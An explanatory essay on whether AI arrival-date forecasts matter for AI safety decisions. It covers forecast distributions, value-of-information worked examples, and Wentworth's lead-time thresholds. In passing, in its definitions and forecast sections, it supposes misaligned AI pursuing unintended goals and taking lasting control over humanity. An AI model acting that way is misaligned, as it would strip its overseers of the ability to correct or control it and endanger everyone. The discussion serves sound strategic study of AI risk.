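# The critique that AI timelines are given too much weight in AI safety strategy

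## What the dispute over AI timelines is about

An AI timeline is an estimate of when a particular kind of artificial intelligence will arrive. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have spent years on such estimates. They survey researchers, extrapolate trends in AI test scores and computing power, pool guesses on forecasting websites, and model how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it.

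Some people in the same field think this effort is aimed at the wrong question, because the date rarely changes what anyone should do. They would rather know how fast AI will advance once it reaches roughly human level, how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment difficulty), who will build the first such systems, and what condition institutions will be in when that happens. Defenders of work on timelines reply that decisions about training, money and policy depend on the date, and that evidence about the date is also evidence about those other questions.

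### The event and the date

An AI timeline predicts when some event will happen, but forecasters choose different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists what people may have in mind: the first AI system with some particular capability, some effect on the physical world, the point when AI has taken over AI research and humans are no longer involved, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, or everyone's death. Years could separate these events, so two people who give different dates may not disagree.

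Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold for transformative AI at AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and an AI takeover, in this literature, means misaligned AI gaining lasting control over humanity. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached, and those that mature later will probably do so in a disrupted world.

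Ord admits that AGI has no sharp boundary. He compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see from the valley and prepare for, even though they can't tell exactly when they enter it. He thinks we are already at that unclear boundary, because a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems count as AGI.

The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI in fact arrives. A timeline is an attempt to estimate that year in advance.

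### Why a timeline is a probability distribution

People usually ask forecasters for a single year, which leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, has a reputation as a leading believer in short timelines. Ord reproduces the distribution Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance at each end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution stretches further toward later dates because such AI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive before the forecast was made.

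Shortening that forecast to "2028" gives a year in which Kokotajlo thought the arrival would probably not happen. If the forecast is given as "four years", Ord suspects almost everyone will hear "three to five". He prefers to divide the same probability distribution by American presidential terms: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of preparing for the right one.

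Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a distribution of this shape. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree, and a narrow forecast requires great confidence that one's own side has better judgment than the other. This reason applies most strongly to people who cannot judge the rival methods for themselves, and Ord addresses it to "most of us" rather than to every specialist. His second reason is that the specialists' own distributions are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably, and since then Kokotajlo's has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

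Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about 3 years to 100 years away. He gives it roughly a 20% chance of arriving within the next five years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) recorded in July 2026, he kept to those figures and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. A distribution this wide removes some of the disagreement between short and long timelines. Ord agrees both with people who warn that the world could change within a few years and with those who answer that ten or twenty years is more likely.

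### Timelines and takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI advances, or how fast it changes the world, once it reaches roughly human level. It is separate from the timeline to human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, superintelligence might follow within months or take another fifteen years. Likewise, a takeoff lasting a few months could begin in 2028 or in 2060.

In practice, timeline forecasts often depend on takeoff speed as well, because the milestones they date lie partway through a takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, uses two such milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human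 experts at virtually all tasks. The forecast date for the second milestone depends on when the AI researcher arrives and how fast AI improves after that, so it can change when a forecaster revises either estimate.

Effects on the world may come later still. Ord told Wiblin that a newly built superintelligence might be like a brilliant graduate with no work experience, and could take from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

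### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The shortest forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually close access to a leading AI company.

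METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

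Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted material can be interpreted in several ways.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later reconsidered. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence on whether automated research leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything else. Many people with long timelines already doubted that it would. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up without AI's help.

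Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made their work 12 times faster. He calculates that if even a 7-fold speed-up were real, the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40% of headcount, from which he infers a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is loose because OpenAI asked about replacing frontier models with the older GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large enough to cast some doubt on the November forecasts.

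Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months.

At the long end, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AGI, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel answered in April and May, well before METR's report, and used a demanding definition under which AI must outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. The 23-year gap between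 the forecasts reflects disagreement about both what will happen and what "AGI" means.

The recent forecasting record is a reason to discount later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI most. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, in 2030; it reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. These errors concern capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output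 or employment by now. The record is therefore stronger evidence against late dates for AI's capabilities than for its effects on the world.

### How the question has shifted

In April 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, published an essay titled *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, believing in short timelines meant thinking there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while believing in long ones meant seeing no sign of it in the next 30. As late as 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By the time Toner wrote, many sceptics were naming dates 10 or 20 years off, which would once have counted as a short timeline. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about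 5 over five years.

One reader objected that Toner was describing technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a roomful of computational physicists whether AI could soon take their jobs, and the physicists had laughed.

Among people who work on AI safety, though, the shift changed what timelines are used for. Toner thinks the old argument made sense when the question was whether to prepare, because preparation was a waste if the technology was decades off and nobody could see it coming. Now that both camps expect advanced AI within a working lifetime, that question is mostly settled. The remaining question, which critics of timelines raise, is whether the date helps anyone choose between ways of preparing.

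### Three versions of the critique

A fact is decision-relevant if learning it could change which available action is best. Critics who say that timelines lack decision relevance can mean different things, and evidence against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others.

The strong version of the critique is that every choice about AI safety would be the same whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2080. A single counterexample would refute it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came close to this claim in the title of *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), but in the comments he denied believing that timelines never matter.

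Wentworth defends a threshold version of the critique, in which dates matter only when arrival is near enough to cut into an action's lead time, the time between starting it and getting its benefit. Beyond that point, he thinks, 30 years and 100 years call for much the same work. Whether dates matter under this version therefore depends on when the question is asked. In 2022, Wentworth could assume that most forecasters ruled out a takeoff in the next year and a half. A reader who accepts both his claim and the November 2026 forecasts should conclude that the date matters now.

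The marginal version, which Ivan Vendrov made in a comment on Wentworth's post, is that an extra hour of forecasting is worth less than an extra hour on some other question. This is a claim about the value of information, the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing an action. Someone can accept it and still think the date matters enormously, if they also think that more study will not pin the date down or that other questions have had less attention. To refute it, a defender of timelines research has to show not only that some decisions depend on the date, but also that further research would improve those decisions by more than work on something else would.

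The critique also varies in whose decisions it covers. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Zach Stein-Perlman warned that some readers would commit a motte-and-bailey, defending the modest claim that timelines are mostly irrelevant to alignment research and then behaving as though they had established the grander claim that timelines are mostly irrelevant to strategy. He thought the difference mattered because people in policy find timelines useful for setting their priorities. Wentworth asked him which decisions he had in mind. Readers would not be wholly to blame for the confusion, because Wentworth opens with a claim about what alignment researchers should work on but a few paragraphs later extends it to recruitment and then to "most actual strategic decisions".

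Besides Wentworth and Vendrov, the critics include Miles Brundage, who wrote in 2022, while working on policy at OpenAI, that research and talk about timelines might be overrated. Ajeya Cotra, who made a well-known timelines forecast, considers takeoff speed more important. On the other side, Carl Shulman answered Brundage with cases from policy and investment. Daniel Paleka and Adam Jermyn disagreed with Wentworth, arguing that timelines offer a clue to what kind of AI will come first. Lifland and colleagues base their call for an industry-wide pause directly on their forecast. Ord belongs to neither camp. He thinks most people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long, and he bases his advice on the whole distribution of possible timelines.

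## How to test whether an arrival date changes the best action

Wentworth, Vendrov and their opponents disagree about how learning the arrival date would affect a decision. Decision theory has a standard way to check such claims, which starts by listing the available actions and estimating how well each would turn out in each scenario.

### Stakes and choice

An arrival date can greatly affect the outcome without changing which action is best. Humanity may be much less likely to survive if transformative AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045, but knowing the date only helps someone choose between two jobs if one is better for 2028 and the other for 2045.

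*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. A regulator wants more of it to go to safety and has to decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan ran the model with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and again with 25%. Taking computing power from customers and spending it on safety early cut the risk to 51% in the first case and 14% in the second. The threshold that determines which source is better to take from was the same in both. The regulator would still care greatly whether the danger was 75% or 25%, but wouldn't need to know in order to choose between customers and capability research.

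In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, write and publish it. Since he thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, the book loses about a fifth of its expected value. That loss is a reason to drop the book only if a faster project is nearly as good, and people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should stick with it about half the time after taking timelines into account. This implies that timelines change the choice in the other half of cases, so his guess doesn't support ignoring them.

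The usual measures of sensitivity show how likely a fact is to change a decision, but not how much the change would gain. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) reexamined a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysis had varied its assumptions one or two at a time and concluded that the best treatment was sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen calculated how much survival would be gained by knowing each of the five exactly before choosing a treatment. The best treatment offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks, and knowing any one of the five would have added less than ten days. The most valuable single fact to learn was one that the original analysis had not flagged. Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves, so the exact figures depend on their judgment, but their 1998 paper, *Sensitivity Analysis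 and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, supports the same conclusion with three other medical decisions.

AI forecasts can mislead planners in a related way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance.

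### The value-of-information formula

For someone who could learn everything relevant before choosing, the value of information is:

E[max over actions of U] − max over actions of E[U]

U is the payoff, which depends on both the action and how the world turns out. E means the average over all possible scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The term on the right is the highest average payoff a person can get by choosing one action without knowing which scenario is real. The term on the left is the average payoff if they find out which scenario is real and then choose the best action for it. It is still an average because nobody knows in advance which scenario they will discover. It can never be smaller than the term on the right, since an informed person can always do what they would have done anyway. The difference between the two is the most that the information could be worth.

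Felli and Hazen trace the formula to a 1966 paper by the decision theorist Ronald Howard. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) apply it to public health in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. In their example, an authority could adopt a policy that halves air pollution from traffic, but the policy is only worth its cost if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 800, so the authority does nothing. If research showed the number was 450, the authority would still do nothing, so it would have gained nothing from the research. If the number turned out to be 700, the authority would adopt the policy and prevent 200 more strokes a year than needed to justify the cost.

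Learning only the arrival date leaves other things unknown. The value of learning the date alone is:

E over dates[max over actions of E[U given the date]] − max over actions of E[U]

The inner average covers whatever is still uncertain once the date is known, such as alignment difficulty. Felli and Hazen note a shortcut for calculating the value of learning a fact, which is to multiply the chance that it changes the choice by the average gain when it does. Learning a date is therefore worth little if it would often change someone's plans but with only a tiny benefit.

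*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a different use of "value of information", in which the Forecasting Research Institute compares how informative forecasting questions are about one another.

### A worked example

Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving soon and a 60% chance of arriving later. Alignment is equally likely to be tractable or hard, whatever the date. Someone must choose between technical alignment work and work towards a negotiated slowdown. The payoffs in this invented example are percentage points taken off the risk of catastrophe.

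| Scenario | Probability | Technical work | Negotiated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, tractable | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Soon, hard | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Later, tractable | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Later, hard | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected payoff | | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Without any information, technical work is the better choice. If the person learns that AI will arrive soon, technical work has an expected payoff of 2.0 and the slowdown 1.5. If they learn that it will arrive later, the expected payoffs are 2.5 and 2.0. Technical work is better in both cases, so learning the date is worth nothing, even though both actions achieve more if AI arrives later.

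Learning how hard alignment is would be worth much more than learning the arrival date. If alignment is tractable, the person carries on with technical work. If it is hard, they switch to the slowdown and get 2.6 points instead of the 0.6 from technical work. There is a 50% chance of this 2-point gain, so the information is worth 1.0 point. With these two actions, the critics are right that timelines are given too much weight.

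A third action is training new researchers. They need years to become useful, so training has a value of 0 if AI arrives soon and 5 if it arrives later, whether alignment is tractable or hard.

| | Two actions | With training added |
|---|---|---|
| Best action without information | Technical work (2.3) | Training (3.0) |
| Value of learning the date | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value of learning the difficulty | 1.0 | 0.5 |

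Training is now the best choice for someone who knows neither fact. If they learn that AI will arrive soon, they switch to technical work and gain 2.0. There is a 40% chance of that, so learning the date is worth 0.8. If they learn that alignment is tractable, they also switch to technical work, but gain only 1.0, because training would have yielded 3.0 on average. If they learn that alignment is hard, training is still better than the slowdown. Learning the difficulty is therefore worth 0.5.

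Adding one action with a long lead time reversed the ranking, even though nobody's beliefs about AI changed. Two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether timelines matter, because only one of them was considering training. Something similar probably explains part of the argument in the comments on Wentworth's post, where Wentworth started from alignment research and Stein-Perlman was thinking about policy.

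The date can matter even if training isn't the best initial choice. If training had a value of 3 in the later scenarios, the person would start with technical work but switch to training if they learned that AI was coming later, and knowing the date would be worth 0.3. The date becomes useless again only if training has a value of 2.5 or less in those scenarios, since it then never beats technical work.

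The value of learning the arrival date also depends on the current forecast. With training valued at 5, someone already 95% sure of a later arrival would train researchers, and would gain only 0.1 from becoming certain. Learning the date is worth most, about 1.1, when the chance of an early arrival is 56%, because training and technical work are then tied. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a 1982 proof by Mehrez and Stulman of a similar result for a simple choice between accepting and rejecting a project. A date that was not worth researching in 2022 could therefore be worth researching now if the two options are closer to tied.

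The example assumes that the date and the difficulty are independent. Paleka and Jermyn would reject that assumption because they think the date is a clue to what kind of AI will come first.

Stakes can also affect a choice that someone has to make without knowing the date. If risk reduction were worth half as much in the later scenarios, training's expected payoff would fall to 1.5, and technical work would narrowly beat it at 1.55. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, largely because an early arrival brings a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular scenario comes true. On those figures, someone who could cut takeover risk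 by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to be sure of having more leverage there. They would still have to weigh how likely each scenario is.

### What research can reveal

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that research reveals the answer. Forecasters can only provide evidence about the date, and weak evidence may be worth nothing.

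In the example with three actions, suppose a forecasting project will report either "soon" or "later", and has a 60% chance of being right whichever is true. A report of "soon" would raise the person's estimate of the chance of an early arrival from 40% to 50%. They would stop training researchers only if that estimate were above 56%, so neither report would change their choice and the project would be worth nothing to them. If the project had a 75% chance of being right, a report of "soon" would raise the estimate to 67% and they would switch. The project would then be worth about 0.23, compared with 0.8 for knowing the date.

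Research can also reduce uncertainty about some questions more than others. Suppose a project on alignment difficulty would be right 90% of the time. It would be worth 0.33, more than the 75% accurate forecast, even though perfect knowledge of the date is worth more than perfect knowledge of the difficulty. If the difficulty project were also right only 75% of the time, its value would fall to less than 0.1. Whether an hour of forecasting is worth less than an hour on other questions, as Vendrov claims, therefore depends on how much an hour of work on each would reveal, as well as on how important the questions are. Jackson and colleagues call the expected gain from a particular study the expected value of sample information, and subtract the study's cost to decide whether it is worth doing.

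The date will probably be hard to narrow. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can check how well forecasters predict AGI, because it has not arrived. They cite a review of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Some influential forecasting models also depend on quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain, for which estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events arrive.

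Still, people's forecasts do respond to evidence. Several changed within days of METR's November report, which measured how fast AI research was already going. This fits the purposes Sarma and colleagues give for forecasting, which are to reduce the risk of surprise and to show officials when to reconsider policies that only make sense on a particular timeline. They don't expect it to identify the year, and they think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice. An indicator can serve both purposes without giving a precise date, provided it changes early enough for officials to act.

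### One job or a large budget

A person choosing a job usually has to commit to one option. Most new evidence about the arrival date won't change that choice, but evidence that makes another job better will change the whole plan.

The blog Multiplier gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options are tied, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years of ordinary work. Replacing that single date with a probability distribution puts the degree slightly ahead.

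The post then replaces the date of transformative AI with the time when people will make the most important decisions about it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance lies before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. On these estimates, the degree loses 15 points of importance and gains 18 (40% of 45). The author next triples the weight on the years before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be easier to see what needs doing, and cuts the weight on the years after 2036 to a third. The degree then loses about 44 points and gains about 17, so it is clearly the worse choice. The author says these weights may be totally wrong, but they determined the result even though the forecast of when AI will arrive stayed the same.

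A funder with a large budget can split it among several kinds of work. Each extra dollar spent on one kind usually does less good than the one before, so the funder should spread the money until the last dollar spent on each kind does equal good. Almost any change in the probabilities then changes the best split at least slightly. Asking whether the date could change the best action is therefore a weak test, and the funder has to ask how much better the new split would be.

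For instance, suppose a funder divides money between projects that help only if AI arrives soon and projects that help only if it arrives later, and each doubling of spending on either adds the same amount of good. The best split then matches the probabilities, so a 40% chance of an early arrival means spending 40% of the money on the first group. If the chance rises to 50%, changing to an even split does only as much good as a 2% larger budget. But if it rises to 90%, raising the first group's share to 90% does as much good as a 73% larger budget.

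Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found the same pattern in a more detailed model of a single funder unsure whether the median arrival date was 2027 or 2039. According to the summary, a funder who went from almost certain of 2039 to almost certain of 2027 could raise their chance of success by a relative 40% by changing how fast they spent, and the opposite change of mind allowed a 20% gain. When the funder's confidence in either date changed by less than 10 percentage points, the gain was close to zero. These results depend on Cook's own guesses about the inputs, and the results section contradicts the summary by reporting larger gains for a funder who was wrongly confident of an early arrival. The model is therefore better evidence that small updates matter little than that one mistake is worse than the other.

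How much funders need to know about the arrival date also depends on how much they already spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, when they should have been spending at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. As long as that was true, a funder could decide to spend a little more without settling the date, though the date would matter in deciding how much more.

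Improving estimates is not always the best use of a funder's time. Keisler (2004) compared ways of choosing which projects to fund and found that ranking them by value for money often added more value than the extra work of refining the estimates. Keisler's projects were ordinary investments, whose returns are much easier to estimate than the benefits of AI safety work. In Gan's model, too, a regulator loses little by fixing how a company divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable, because that changes which divisions the regulator can accept.

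Workers and funders may also have reason to prepare for different dates. Forethought suggests that people who can start work on preventing a takeover immediately have the most leverage if AI research is automated in closer to two years than ten, because there won't be time to train many others. Funders have more leverage if it takes closer to ten years, because new organisations and staff need time to absorb large sums. Ord adds that the field can prepare for both early and late arrival, which one person usually can't. The good a person does by preparing for one date therefore depends on how many others are doing the same. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk lean strongly towards early arrival and undervalue work that needs five or more years to pay off. If he is right, a newcomer might do more good by preparing for 2040 even if they thought 2030 was more likely.

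## How long the work takes, and when the date starts to matter

In the worked example, the arrival date was worth knowing because training researchers takes years to produce results. Wentworth based his 2022 case against timelines on lead times like this. He asked how long the useful actions take, and concluded that most take too little time for a distant date to affect them.

### Wentworth's two thresholds

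Wentworth estimates that if alignment researchers decided today to use the best idea they have, they would need at most about 18 months to implement it, run basic tests and deploy it. He suspects the true figure is under six months, but he allows more time because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. When a reader asked about the estimate, he replied that complicated software projects generally take about that long. If a competent team takes longer, it has probably run into an unsolved research problem, which would mean the idea wasn't ready.

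So, in Wentworth's view, nobody needs to start implementing yet if takeoff is more than 18 months away. Whether researchers have three years or eighty, they should work on understanding the problem better and finding better ideas. This work doesn't have to be pure theory, since experiments and engineering may be the best way to learn.

Recruitment and training take longer. A research group might have to choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study and an experienced person who can contribute now but has little room to improve. It also has to decide how much time its researchers should spend on mentoring. Wentworth agrees that these choices depend on the date, but only if AGI may be less than about five years away. If it is further off, he would invest heavily in new people. He writes that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may greatly affect humanity's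 chances of survival, but doesn't matter for most strategic decisions.

The argument assumes that implementation is quick and that the best way to look for new ideas is the same however long the search can last. Readers challenged both assumptions in the comments.

### Does the search depend on how long it can last?

A commenter called sudo pointed out that some alignment work, such as defining what an agent is, could be very valuable but only after years. Other work brings small gains quickly, such as better ways of confining an AI system, which might provide a few extra weeks. Sudo compared this to self-driving cars, where a company's deadline affects which ideas it looks for. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon will rely on detailed maps, extra sensors and special road markings, while one that wants a car to drive anywhere will train a much more general system.

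Wentworth disagreed, and called this a crux. He thinks the theoretical progress that matters usually comes from solving problems that block many approaches at once, so it helps quick strategies as well as slow ones. His research on abstraction grew out of theoretical questions about agents, but he thinks it could also help with interpretability tools, which are used to study what happens inside a model. If most good theory works like this, slow research produces useful results before it is finished, and its deadline matters less. However, his evidence is a single case from his own work, and he says only that the practical benefits are possible.

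Jacob Cannell argued that early theoretical work might already be too late to matter. In his view, contributions to a technology come roughly in order of abstraction, from scientists' exploratory work to engineering. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their flyer designs. If AGI is less than ten years away, he reasons, most of the theory behind it already exists, and it is probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggests becoming more of a research engineer or getting to know the people who will build it.

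This would move the threshold for theoretical research from 18 months to about ten years. But the finished theory Cannell lists, including Bayesian statistics, optimisation and neuroscience, is what people need to make AI capable. That doesn't show that the theory needed to align AI already exists, or that new alignment theory would come too late to use. New ideas can also spread faster than his aviation example suggests. Ord remarked in the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old. Cannell's argument is stronger as career advice, because someone who spends five years training has used up half of a ten-year window.

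### Is 18 months the right figure?

Sudo also asked why people shouldn't try to shorten the 18 months. If takeoff might be close, a funder could pay engineers to start building the best current alignment idea into commercial models now. That might waste money if AGI is decades away, but it could be very important if it isn't. Wentworth replied that timelines do matter when they are that short.

Another commenter, Jack R, asked whether AI might do more of the deployment work itself. Wentworth agreed that faster implementation would make the threshold even shorter. If AI sped up that work by a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic's research, 18 months would become about 11. But researchers couldn't necessarily start any later, because the same tools would also bring takeoff closer.

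Wentworth's estimate covers engineering, but deployment also depends on other people's cooperation. A reply post from 2022, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, proposes a secure environment, free for academic researchers, where developers could check new AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The post warns that persuading developers to use the environment consistently may take time, even after it is built. Any alignment method could face the same delay if its inventors don't work for the company that has to adopt it. Eighteen months may therefore be too short for the whole job, even if it is more than enough for the software.

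The reply post mostly accepts both of Wentworth's thresholds but rejects his conclusion. Its author expected AGI in about ten years, give or take five, if research continued as usual. The author also put the chance of a self-improving AI setting off an explosive takeoff at about 5% within five years, and perhaps 10% in the five years after that. Because as few as five years might be left, the author assigned a lower expected value to mentoring and research that needs many consecutive years.

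The post doesn't estimate how much the possibility of advanced AI arriving early lowers a project's expected value. A 5% chance of explosive takeoff would take only about 5% off the value of a project that delivers in year five, and the chance that ordinary research produces advanced AI early would lower it somewhat further. Few choices between projects are close enough for that to matter. Still, the post is right that even an unlikely early arrival can reduce a project's expected value, and simply comparing the project's length with the expected arrival date misses this.

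### Wentworth's rule applied to 2026 forecasts

In his replies, Wentworth also said that timelines matter when there is a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff within about 18 months. When Sudo asked him to suppose that implementation took five years, Wentworth said he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. This makes sense, because someone who expects AGI in ten years will usually think there is some chance of it within five.

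Eighteen months from December 2026 is mid-2028, and five years is the end of 2031. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they followed Wentworth's rule, they would tell alignment researchers to start implementing their best idea now.

The rule is harder to apply to less extreme forecasts. In a comment that Wiblin read to Ord, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and less than 10% within 18 months. Both forecasts put substantial probability within the five-year limit for training. Wentworth never said what probability counts as nontrivial, so it is unclear whether Ord's chance of arrival within 18 months is high enough to affect research.

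Wentworth's advice hardly changes under the longest forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median forecasts put the chance that they agree by 2039 at 25%. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2031 must be lower.

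In 2022, most forecasters following the rule would have done the same thing, despite their disagreements. Now, whether someone following it would stop looking for new ideas or carry on depends on whose forecast they believe.

Someone also has to notice when the threshold is near. The commenter ryan_b doubted that anyone would start implementing because a forecast made three and a half years earlier had predicted five years. They would more sensibly check whether the developments behind the forecast were on track. Anyone who follows Wentworth's rule therefore needs good short-range forecasts, even if they can ignore the argument over whether the timeline is 30 years or 100.

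### The date as a discount

The rule also has nothing to say about what to do with a 35% chance of arrival. If every researcher starts implementing, there is a 65% chance that they stopped looking for better ideas too soon. An alternative is to reduce the value of each future benefit by the chance that AI arrives first:

V = Σ b(t) × P(T > t)

V is the project's expected value, b(t) is the benefit it delivers in year t, and T is the date transformative AI arrives. P(T > t) is the chance that it has not arrived by the end of year t. Σ means adding up the results for every year.

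Suppose this chance falls in equal steps from 0.9 in year 1 to 0.5 in year 5. A project that delivers 5 units of benefit at the end of year 5 has an expected value of 2.5. A project that delivers 1 unit at the end of each year has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 3.5. The first project would have to deliver 1.4 times as much to match the second. Wentworth's thresholds would be exact only if people knew the arrival date, because benefits would then count in full before that date and not at all after it.

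We can also use the formula to test his claim about 10, 30 and 100 years. For simplicity, we assume that AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The table shows how many times better a slower option must be to match a faster one, depending on how much later its benefits come.

| Median arrival | 18 months later | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 1.41 | 3.17 | 10.08 |
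| 10 years away | 1.11 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 30 years away | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 100 years away | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

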